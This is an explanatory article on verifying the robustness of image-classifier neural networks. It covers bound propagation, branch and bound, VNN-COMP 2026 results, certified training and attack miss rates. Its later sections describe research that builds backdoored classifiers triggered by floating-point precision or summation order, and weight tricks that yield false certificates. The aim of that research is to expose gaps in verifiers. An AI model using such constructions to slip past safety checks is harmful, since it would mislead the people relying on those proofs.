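The separate upper lines allow y1 + y2 to reach 3 at x1 = 1, but this inequality limits it to 2. With c = 2.5, the margin is therefore at least 0.5, and the proof needs no splits. A cutting plane is an inequality like this one, which holds for the real network but excludes some points that the relaxation allows. Finding useful cutting planes is hard, because describing many units together exactly may require exponentially many inequalities. GCP-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, takes cutting planes from a mixed-integer solver and adds them to its linear bounds.

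The β in the name is a multiplier that accounts for the conditions splitting introduces. Suppose the verifier has the lower bound 1 − x1 − x2 on the half of the square where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Over the whole square, this bound can be as low as −1. But x1 + x2 is never positive on this half, so adding any positive multiple β of it leaves a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the sum is exactly 1, and the verifier is finished with this half. The β variant adjusts one such multiplier for each split, also by gradient steps.

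### How current tools combine the methods

A current verifier usually starts with the cheapest method that might settle the question:

1. Run an attack such as PGD. A counterexample ends the job.
2. Compute quick linear bounds. If the margin's lower bound is positive, the proof is complete.
3. Improve the bounds by adjusting the slopes.
4. Start branch and bound, with multipliers for the splits and possibly cutting planes, and continue until there is an answer or the time runs out.

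The attack saves time on images that are easy to break, but it can't replace the later steps. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten 8 for which PGD found no counterexample at ε = 0.1, even with 200 steps and ten restarts, but an exhaustive search found a neighbour that the network classified as a 2.

Steps 2 to 4 run well on graphics processors, because computing the bounds uses the same kinds of matrix operation as running and training a network. The verifier can also compute bounds for many parts of the neighbourhood at once. De Palma and colleagues solved several hundred linear programs at once on a single graphics processor, and their verifier was up to 50 times as fast on average as earlier complete ones. Their method of computing bounds differs from CROWN, but both still give a valid bound if the program stops early.

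### Encoding haze, blur and rotation

These methods need a neighbourhood that linear conditions can describe. The mixed-integer encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, for example, requires a region with flat sides or a union of such regions. A maximum-change ball qualifies because each pixel value has a lower and an upper limit. For other changes, the verifier can treat the strength of the change as the input and add a layer that computes the pixels from it.

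Haze is the easiest case. The haze formula from DeepCert can be rearranged as

x′ = x + s·(C − x)

The original picture x and the haze colour C are fixed, so every pixel is a linear function of the single number s. The extra layer takes s as its only input and has weights C − x and constants x. Brightness works the same way until pixel values reach 0 or 1. The program must then clip each value v to that range, which it can do with two ReLU units, as ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1).

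In the two-input example, haze of colour 1 turns (0, 0) into (s, s). The sums in the hidden layer become 2s and 0, so with c = 2.5 the margin is 2.5 − 2s, which is at least 0.5. If an engineer instead records only that each input lies between 0 and 1, interval propagation must allow for points such as (1, 0), and its lower bound on the margin falls to −0.5. Keeping s as the input ensures that the two pixels stay equal.

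If a blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 3 by 3 block around it, the verifier can take the nine weights as its inputs instead of the 3,072 pixel values. The weights are at least zero and add up to 1, and each new pixel is a linear function of them. This neighbourhood also includes shifts by one pixel, because all the weight may fall on one neighbouring pixel, so a counterexample may not be a blurred picture.

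Rotation is harder because pixel values follow curves as the angle changes. The verifier encloses each curve between two straight lines. Suppose a pixel's value is t² when the picture has completed a fraction t of its rotation. This value always lies between t − 0.25 and t, so the verifier can use t as the input, with an error term of up to 0.25 for this pixel. If it handles the first half of the rotation separately, the maximum error for that half shrinks to 0.0625.

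Splitting the range of angles makes the description more accurate, but each piece needs its own proof. The error terms also allow some images that no rotation produces, so a counterexample may not be a real view, as with the camera movements that Durand and colleagues studied.

### Why exact verification is hard

Each unstable unit can double the number of cases in branch and bound. Two unstable units give at most four cases, and the example needed three. With 300 unstable units, the number of cases could reach 2^300, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues needed far fewer on their networks of 300 units, because tighter bounds settled most units without a split. Still, no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

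Katz and colleagues argued that this difficulty is unavoidable by translating a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can evaluate this clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C))

The result for a clause is 1 if at least one of its three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The results for n clauses add up to n only if all the clauses hold. A fast way to decide whether a network's output can reach n would therefore also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT, and nobody knows a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

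The translation works only if the network's inputs are practically 0 or 1. To ensure this, Katz and colleagues required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a very small number. But x = 0.5 makes this expression 0, so it passes too. (One could instead require ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) to equal 0.5, which is true only at 0 and 1.)

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in both halves of the original proof. They also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It becomes tractable if the number of ReLU units stays below a fixed limit, because the verifier can then check every combination of active and inactive units, and each combination leaves only linear conditions.

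Verification remains hard even if an approximate answer is acceptable. Li and colleagues cite a proof that, unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast verifier can certify even a fixed fraction of the true robust radius on every network. But these results are about the worst case. A particular classifier may be easier to verify, and training can make a network much easier.

### "Proven", "counterexample" and "unknown"

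A verifier returns one of three answers. "Proven" means the margin is positive for every input in the neighbourhood, provided the verifier is sound. "Counterexample" comes with an input that anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" means the verifier found neither a proof nor a counterexample, and some tools report it as a timeout.

The two-input example shows why an answer of "unknown" isn't evidence of a fault. For each method, the table gives its lower bound on the margin over the whole square and its answer.

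| Method | c = 2.5 (robust) | c = 1.99 (faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1.5, unknown | −2.01, unknown |
| Separate straight lines | −0.5, unknown | −1.01, unknown |
| Straight lines with the cutting plane | 0.5, proven | −0.01, unknown |
| Branch and bound | 0.5, proven | counterexample (1, 0) |

The first two methods return "unknown" for both the robust network and the faulty one, so that result doesn't distinguish them. Even the bound of −0.01, which happens to be the exact minimum, doesn't prove a fault by itself, because it doesn't show whether any real input reaches that value. The verifier has to run the network at a suitable point to find out.

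A complete verifier also returns "unknown" when it runs out of time. When Gowal and colleagues measured the share of images without a proof, they gave the exact solver ten minutes per image, then tried a linear relaxation, and counted any image still unsettled as open to attack. This is safe for calculating certified accuracy, but it may overstate how many images have counterexamples. It is therefore best to report proofs, counterexamples and unknowns separately.

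An engineer can rerun the unknown cases with a longer time limit, tighter bounds or a smaller radius. With c = 2.5, using separate straight lines does not settle whether the network is robust on the whole square. But on a ball of radius 0.8 around (0, 0), the same method gives a margin of at least 2.5 − 3 × 0.8 = 0.1, so the network is robust there.

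## What verifiers can settle today, and what tests miss on the same networks

The best public evidence of how often verifiers return something other than "unknown" comes from the annual VNN-COMP contest. Every tool in it works on the same networks and neighbourhoods, so the results also let us compare tests with proofs.

### The 2026 contest

In July 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on the main track's 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each instance, and the limits usually add up to no more than six hours per benchmark. Each team chooses one of several equally priced rented machines, with or without a graphics processor.

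A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and two simpler ones, which finished ninth and twelfth.

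| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It mostly combines known methods, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It received no penalties, but this is only weak evidence that its code is correct, because the organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

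The contest is growing, but its totals don't measure progress from year to year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again, but on a different set of problems. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that future contests include benchmarks designed to track progress.

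α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the 2026 instances, but this figure says little about image classifiers. Almost a third of the instances (1,080) concern small networks that classify sentences and have only 30 inputs. α,β-CROWN settled all of these, and they account for 662 of its 1,182 counterexamples.

Across the whole track, it gave one wrong answer and left 208 instances open. Of these, 207 involve networks that classify images, generate them or detect objects in them. It settled 961 of the 1,168 instances (82%) in the 11 benchmarks made up of such networks.

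### Network size and neighbourhood size

The largest network in the contest was not the hardest to verify. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on four of the image benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Neighbourhood | Instances | Proven | Counterexample | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | all pixel values, by up to 1/255 | 200 | at least 117 | 0 | at most 83 |
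| Three binary networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | all pixel values, at five radii | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | minute camera movements | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG-16 instances, with a time limit of about 20 minutes each. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

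The size of the neighbourhoods partly explains this. A unit in VGG-16's first layer takes input from only a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, so altering one pixel can affect only a few hundred of that layer's 3.2 million outputs. The others stay the same, which leaves the verifier few unstable units to handle. A proof for one altered pixel also covers far fewer images than a proof that lets every pixel change. The 18 proofs therefore don't show that a verifier can handle VGG-16 at the radii common in attack tests.

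The transformers are hard to verify for other reasons. A transformer compares parts of the picture with one another. This involves multiplications and exponentials as well as simple units such as ReLU, and a verifier needs separate bounds for each operation. To make verification feasible, the α,β-CROWN team, who proposed the benchmark, used only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. These networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

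### How the instances were chosen

Benchmark designers often remove the easy cases. For the transformers, they ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts on each image and dropped every image for which it found a counterexample. They also dropped the images that a quick linear bound could prove robust. For classifiers of CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), they again dropped the images that were easy to prove robust, but kept some with known counterexamples, which made up about 18% of the total.

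Another benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a program that adds unstable units to a network without changing the function it computes. A verifier may therefore take much longer on the rewritten network, although both networks are equally robust.

The main track may also leave out the hardest problems. A benchmark counts there only if at least half the participants vote for it, and teams have little reason to vote for one that no tool can handle.

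The networks are also unusual. The CIFAR-100 classifiers, for example, were trained with the same kind of linear bounds that verifiers use. A team that trains a classifier in the ordinary way shouldn't expect the contest's success rates. In the short trial by Melis and colleagues, α,β-CROWN proved nothing about the attack-trained teachers.

### Training a network to be provable

Attack-based training minimises the loss on the worst neighbour that an attack finds. This loss is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, because the attack may miss a worse neighbour. Certified training, which Gowal and colleagues used to make interval bounds tight, minimises an upper bound on the true worst-case loss.

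The two-input example with c = 2.5 shows both the benefit and the price. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of −1.5 on its margin, although the network is robust. Suppose training multiplies the outputs of both hidden units by 0.6. Each output then lies between 0 and 1.2, so interval propagation gives

margin ≥ 2.5 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.1

This proves robustness on the whole square without any splitting, but the network now responds less to its inputs. At (1.5, 0), outside the square, the original network gives the other class a score of 3 and predicts it, while the new network gives that class only 1.8 and so predicts the first class. If pictures at that point belong to the other class, the change has made the network easier to verify but less accurate.

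Current methods reduce this loss of accuracy by mixing the two kinds of training:

loss = (1 − w) · (loss on the attacked image) + w · (loss from the interval bounds)

The weight w is small, and Melis and colleagues tried values from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As they lowered w, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the interval bounds had too little influence. The mixed loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but it doesn't need to be, because a verifier checks the finished network.

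The following table compares interval bounds alone with one mixed method, using results from a shared library that Melis and colleagues cite.

| Test | Interval only, ordinary | Interval only, certified | Mixed, ordinary | Mixed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

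At the small radii, mixing considerably improved both ordinary accuracy and the certified share. At 8/255, it recovered almost six points of ordinary accuracy but hardly changed the certified share.

Training with tighter bounds consistently gives worse networks than training with interval propagation. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation from earlier work, that tight bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

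Their own method changes the attack term by training the student network to match the probabilities that an attack-trained teacher assigns to the clean image, even when the student is given an attacked copy. If the teacher gives 70% to "truck" and 25% to "automobile", the target difference between the student's two scores is ln(0.70/0.25) ≈ 1.03. Training on the label "truck" alone would keep increasing that difference without limit. On TinyImageNet, the method reached 40.06% ordinary and 28.19% certified accuracy.

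A network's design can also make proofs easier. SortNet is designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its outputs can change when its input changes. At 8/255 it had the highest certified accuracy in the comparison, 40.39%, with 54.84% ordinary accuracy. But at 2/255 its certified accuracy was 56.94%, well below that of the mixed methods.

### The images that remain undecided

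Verifiers leave some images undecided even on networks trained for verification. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six such networks for the 2026 contest and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the first three columns of figures below. The last column adds the undecided share to the certified share to give the range for true robust accuracy.

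| Network | Ordinary | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
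| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the standard network's. But the range of possible values for its true robust accuracy contains the standard network's whole range, so it could be either more robust or less robust than the standard one. The proofs show only that the wide network is harder to verify.

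The undecided cases also took about 35 days of computing time, nearly half of it on the wide network at 2/255. In total, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images, after 1,000 seconds on each. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck for research on certified training, since a better network has limited practical value if nobody has the computing time to prove that it is better.

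For the contest, he selected 60 images from these runs, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. With a limit of about six minutes per image, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck 33.

### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best attack-tested network mentioned earlier has a robust accuracy of 71.1%, while Kaulen's standard network has a certified accuracy of 35.49%. The first figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy and the second is a lower bound, so by themselves they don't show that the first network is twice as robust.

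The verifier has settled nearly every image for the second network, so that network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%. The first network's could be anywhere from zero to 71.1%. It has withstood strong attacks, so it may well be more robust, but no proof supports that. A buyer who needs evidence of resistance to known attacks would prefer the first network, and one who needs guarantees for individual images would prefer the second.

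The two measures can also rank the same pair of networks differently. Melis and colleagues trained two student networks with the same teacher and settings. One copied the teacher's output probabilities, and the other, trained with an earlier method called CC-DIST, copied the values in the teacher's internal layers.

| Test | Student copies | Ordinary | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
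| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | probabilities | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | internal values | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | probabilities | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | internal values | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | probabilities | 41.38% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | internal values | 43.79% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

At 2/255, copying internal values does 1.6 points better under attack but 5.4 points worse on certification. The same reversal occurs on TinyImageNet.

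Establishing that one network is more robust than another on a test set requires its certified accuracy to exceed the other's accuracy under attack. None of the three pairs meets this condition. The pair at 8/255 comes closest, with the first student's certified accuracy (35.60%) 0.09 points below the second student's accuracy under attack (35.69%).

### How many counterexamples does PGD miss?

The earlier example of a handwritten 8 showed that PGD can miss a counterexample. Estimating how often this happens requires results from both an attack and a verifier on many of the same images. The contest provides these results through SuperSimple, a tool that Kaulen deliberately kept basic. It runs PGD, then tries two quick linear bounds, and stops if neither proves the property. He ran it on a machine without a graphics processor.

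SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. In the next table, "best tool" means the one that found the most counterexamples, and the last column shows the number of instances for which that tool gave no correct answer.

| Benchmark | Instances | Found by SuperSimple | Found by best tool | Not settled by best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
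| TinyImageNet classifier | 200 | 35 | 39 | 22 |
| Kaulen's six networks | 60 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Small fully connected image classifiers | 180 | 126 | 127 | 28 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 38 | 47 | 0 |
| Networks that encode 3-SAT problems | 100 | 34 | 50 | 0 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 0 | 45 | 1 |

On the four image benchmarks, SuperSimple's PGD attack found 205 counterexamples and the best tools found 210, so PGD missed at least five, or about 2% of those known. PGD found no counterexample on 435 instances. Verifiers proved 318 of these robust and left up to 112 undecided.

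When PGD found no counterexample, the network was usually robust. The true number of misses could still be much higher than five, because the undecided instances may also contain counterexamples. The best tools also run their own attacks first, so they may share some of PGD's weaknesses.

These results took at most 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and about 30 seconds on the fully connected classifiers. PGD finds nearly all the known failures on networks like these. The verifier takes longer and mainly adds proofs of robustness. On CIFAR-100, for example, α,β-CROWN proved 127 images robust, while SuperSimple proved none. But SuperSimple had little chance of proving any, because the designers had already removed images that a quick bound could prove robust.

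The transformer benchmark tests a much stronger attack, PGD with 1,000 restarts, which had already found no counterexamples for any of the benchmark's 200 images. Neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck found one either, and α,β-CROWN proved at least 117 of the images robust. PGD may have missed counterexamples for the remaining images, but nobody has found one.

PGD does much worse on networks that are hard for gradient search. The 3-SAT networks have a counterexample only where every input is exactly 0 or 1 and the values satisfy a logical formula. SuperSimple found a counterexample for 34 of the 50 networks that have one. For SoundnessBench, the α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples where PGD was unlikely to reach them. SuperSimple found none of these, while α,β-CROWN found 45. These networks are artificial, so the miss rates don't carry over to ordinary classifiers, but they show that a low miss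 rate on one kind of network doesn't guarantee a low miss rate on another.

The traffic-sign networks, a more natural example, replace the values between layers with +1 or −1. Like the rounding defence described earlier, this step has a slope of zero almost everywhere. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples on 36 of the 45 instances, Vibecheck on 22 and PyRAT on one, so an engineer who relied on PyRAT alone would have missed 35 known failures. No tool proved any instance robust.

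### "No violation" from a sample

SobolBox tries to do a verifier's job by testing alone. Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar designed it to work only with a network's inputs and outputs, in four steps:

1. Run the network on a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills the neighbourhood more evenly than random draws.
2. Start from the points with the most extreme outputs and use optimisation to push the outputs further.
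3. Search near the resulting extremes for a counterexample.
4. If there is none, and the range of outputs found so far excludes a violation, report that the property holds.

On the two-input network with c = 1.99, step 2 would probably move the lowest sampled point to the edge x1 = 1 and expose the fault. But the range in step 4 contains only the outputs SobolBox has found, so it may be narrower than the true range. Das therefore describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The confidence isn't quantified, and the 3/n bound doesn't apply because the points in a Sobol sequence aren't independent random draws.

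In the contest, SobolBox received credit for 204 "no violation" answers. All but one were for networks with at most five inputs, where a sample can cover the neighbourhood fairly well. It was correct every time on 32 networks with two inputs.

SobolBox also got two answers wrong, both on a benchmark with five inputs. One network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and a second estimates the distance from the picture. Of the 21 instances, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved eight and found counterexamples for 12. SobolBox found ten counterexamples and received credit for nine answers of "no violation". Its two wrong answers match the two counterexamples it missed, so it apparently declared two faulty cases safe. It earned 190 points for its correct answers and lost 300 for the wrong ones.

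No verifier proved more than eight of the nine answers credited as "property holds", so at least one was credited without a proof. The contest organisers accepted it because no tool produced a counterexample.

On MetaRoom's photographs, which have 5,376 values each, SobolBox found four of the six known counterexamples but never concluded that a property held. It rejects any network with more than 21,201 inputs, including VGG-16.

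### Proofs for a few altered pixels

Most of the proofs so far concern small changes to every pixel value. If an attacker may change a few pixels by any amount, the verifier has to cover every choice of pixels. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so there are about 2.4 × 10^12 ways to choose five of them.

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses branch and bound on these choices. It starts with a linear lower bound on the margin. The worst five-pixel change is easy to find for a linear function: work out how much each pixel could lower the function, then add up the five largest amounts. If the bound is still positive after this change, the proof is complete.

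If the linear bound isn't good enough, the program divides the problem according to which pixels change. It may fix one pixel as altered and leave the other four open, which tightens the bound. One successful proof then covers all of the roughly 15.5 billion five-pixel sets that contain the fixed pixel. If the bound still isn't good enough, the program fixes a second pixel, and so on. Once it has fixed all five, it passes the case to a mixed-integer solver.

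The program can also begin with larger groups of pixels, chosen so that together they cover every possible set. Before it starts, it tries a sample of cases to estimate which plan will be fastest.

Deng and colleagues first ran an attack called σ-zero and set aside every image for which it found a counterexample by changing no more than the permitted number of pixels. They then tried to prove that the remaining images had no such counterexample. The totals below cover 1,058 correctly classified images across 11 small classifiers of digits or clothing.

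| Pixels that may change | Attack found a counterexample | Proven robust | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

With three pixels, FocusBranch proved the networks robust on every image where the attack had found no counterexample. The attack had therefore missed none, and the networks' robust accuracy on the chosen images is known exactly. With four pixels, the attack missed at most ten. With six, it may have missed anywhere from none to 279, because FocusBranch could not settle the remaining images.

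Proofs also take longer as the number of pixels grows. On the 11 networks, successful proofs with three pixels took on average between under 0.1 seconds and about 17 seconds, depending on the network. With five pixels, the average was 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, on a server with four high-end graphics processors. FocusBranch had a time limit of 30 minutes per image.

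FocusBranch is still a large improvement over earlier verifiers. Of the 740 five-pixel cases that the attack hadn't broken, it proved 641, while the best earlier tool proved 375. Part of the gain comes from processing many cases at once on the graphics processor, which the earlier tool can't do.

These networks are tiny by current standards, with between 384 and 4,504 hidden units. Deng and colleagues also tried one with 34,688 units, but allowed only three pixels to change. They proved eight of nine images robust, at an average of 13 minutes each. On a small CIFAR-10 classifier, where each pixel has three colour values, they proved four of five images robust.

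## How a proof can be wrong about the running system

A verifier proves a statement about a mathematical function with exact weights and sums. The program that runs in a car or a factory computes with rounded numbers, often after resizing or compressing the picture. A statement correctly proved about the function can therefore be false for the program. A verifier can also have a bug and wrongly report that a statement is proved.

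### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2^24) fits exactly, but just above that only even numbers do. In 32-bit arithmetic, working from left to right,

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

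16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 back down to 16,777,216, so the 1 disappears. In 64-bit arithmetic, both lines give 1, and the problem begins only at 2^53, about nine quadrillion.

A unit in an image classifier may add up thousands of products. A graphics processor splits such a sum into parts and adds them in parallel. The order of the additions can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch, and it can change from one run to the next.

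The resulting differences are normally tiny, so they matter only when the margin is close to zero. Take the two-input example with c = 2.00000001. Its smallest margin is 0.00000001, so it is robust on the whole square, and a verifier that uses exact arithmetic can prove this. A 32-bit program can't store this value of c and uses 2 instead. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 3/2^24 (about 0.00000018), it also rounds the first unit's output up slightly. The margin then depends on the order of the subtraction:

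- (c − first unit) − second unit = −0.00000006
- c − (first unit + second unit) = 0

Neither result is positive, so the proven property is false for this program. With c = 2.5, the smallest margin is 0.5, millions of times larger than these errors, so no order of operations can change the answer.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed program can produce.

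Many verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up. This accounts for rounding in the verifier's own calculation, but it doesn't make the verifier practically sound, because the running program may add the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a unit adds 1, 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216. In that order, every partial sum can be represented exactly as a 32-bit floating-point number, so the verifier correctly calculates exactly 2. A program that starts with 16,777,216 and then adds each 1 separately rounds away both ones. After subtracting 16,777,216 it gets 0, which is outside the verifier's range.

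Szász and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. If a program may add numbers in any order, there is always some sum for which interval propagation in a single order misses a possible result. The same is true of the linear bounds in CROWN and similar methods.

They then built networks to exploit the gap by adding detectors to a digit classifier. Detectors are small units whose output depends on how the computer does its arithmetic. One distinguishes 32-bit from 64-bit precision, and three others respond to the order of addition. A detector can switch on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that changes the network's answers. Accuracy is 98.11% with the backdoor off and 0.11% with it on.

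Szász and colleagues ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight settings, using every combination of two software libraries, two kinds of processor and batches of one or ten images. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, one network misclassified almost every image when it received them one at a time, but worked normally on batches of ten. The researchers also tested whether any of eight verifiers would certify a network with a backdoor, using the first 100 test images.

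| What triggers the backdoor | Settings in which it was active | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, by design | all eight |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | none |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | all eight |

MIPVerify is the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, and α,β-CROWN builds on β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. The other four verifiers (DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) detected the harder order backdoor, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck because those methods don't guarantee it. The last row is weaker evidence of a practical danger than the others because its backdoor never activated in any tested setting.

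Earlier attacks exploited narrower weaknesses. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that refute a complete verifier's claims about an already trained network. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the deployed program use different precision. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network that causes numerical errors in a verifier's mixed-integer solver. When Szász and colleagues tested that network, it misled MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all rely on optimisation, but not β-CROWN or the other methods based purely on bounds.

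### Networks that nobody has tampered with

The backdoored networks show that a proof can fail completely in deployment, but they don't show that this is likely for an ordinary network. Their detectors need weights that add up to 16,777,216 or more, and an engineer can look for weights of that size.

The best evidence about ordinary networks comes from *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). Murray tested a certifier that computes a Lipschitz constant K and certifies an image if its margin is greater than K·ε. The certifier uses exact arithmetic, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network. The test covered three 32-bit classifiers, one each for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10.

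He first searched for false certificates at any radius and for any input. He stopped after finding 30 per classifier, all at Euclidean radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He then used PGD to search around the test images certified at the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, for 8-bit images that the program classified differently. He found none. PGD can miss counterexamples, but rounding errors in these networks are so small compared with most margins that false certificates at those radii are improbable.

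Lower precision makes the problem more relevant in practice. With 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009. Changing one stored pixel value in an 8-bit image by a single step moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.0039, so some of these radii are as large as a real change to such an image. However, the inputs he found were not limited to 8-bit values.

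Murray also showed how an attacker who controls the weights can enlarge the errors. He added a constant of a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same.

The trick also works on the two-input example with c = 2.5. Adding B = 16,777,218 inside each hidden unit makes both units active everywhere on the square. After subtracting 2B from the sum of their outputs, the exact margin is 2.5 − 2·x1, which is still at least 0.5. But at (1, 0), a 32-bit program rounds 16,777,219 up to 16,777,220 in both units, so the wrong class scores 4 instead of 2 and the margin is −1.5.

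Murray's altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but PGD found counterexamples for 24 of those. PGD also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) for the altered clothing classifier and 370 (7.9%) for the altered CIFAR-10 classifier.

### Bugs in verifiers

Besides rounding, flaws in the certifier itself can cause false proofs. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues. One was a bug that made its Lipschitz constants far too small for networks with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next. This barely changed the network's outputs, but the certifier then reported that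 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

The second flaw made the certifier accept, at any radius, any input for which all classes have the same score. Such an input lies on the boundary between classes, so the smallest change can alter the answer. The third was a rounding error that turned some Lipschitz constants into zero.

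A false proof is hard to notice if nobody knows a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained networks with counterexamples in known places. Their training has two aims:

1. The network must misclassify one chosen neighbour near the edge of the ball, but only by a small margin, so that the failure doesn't attract an attack.
2. It must classify correctly the neighbours that PGD finds during training, including those from up to 300 recent rounds.

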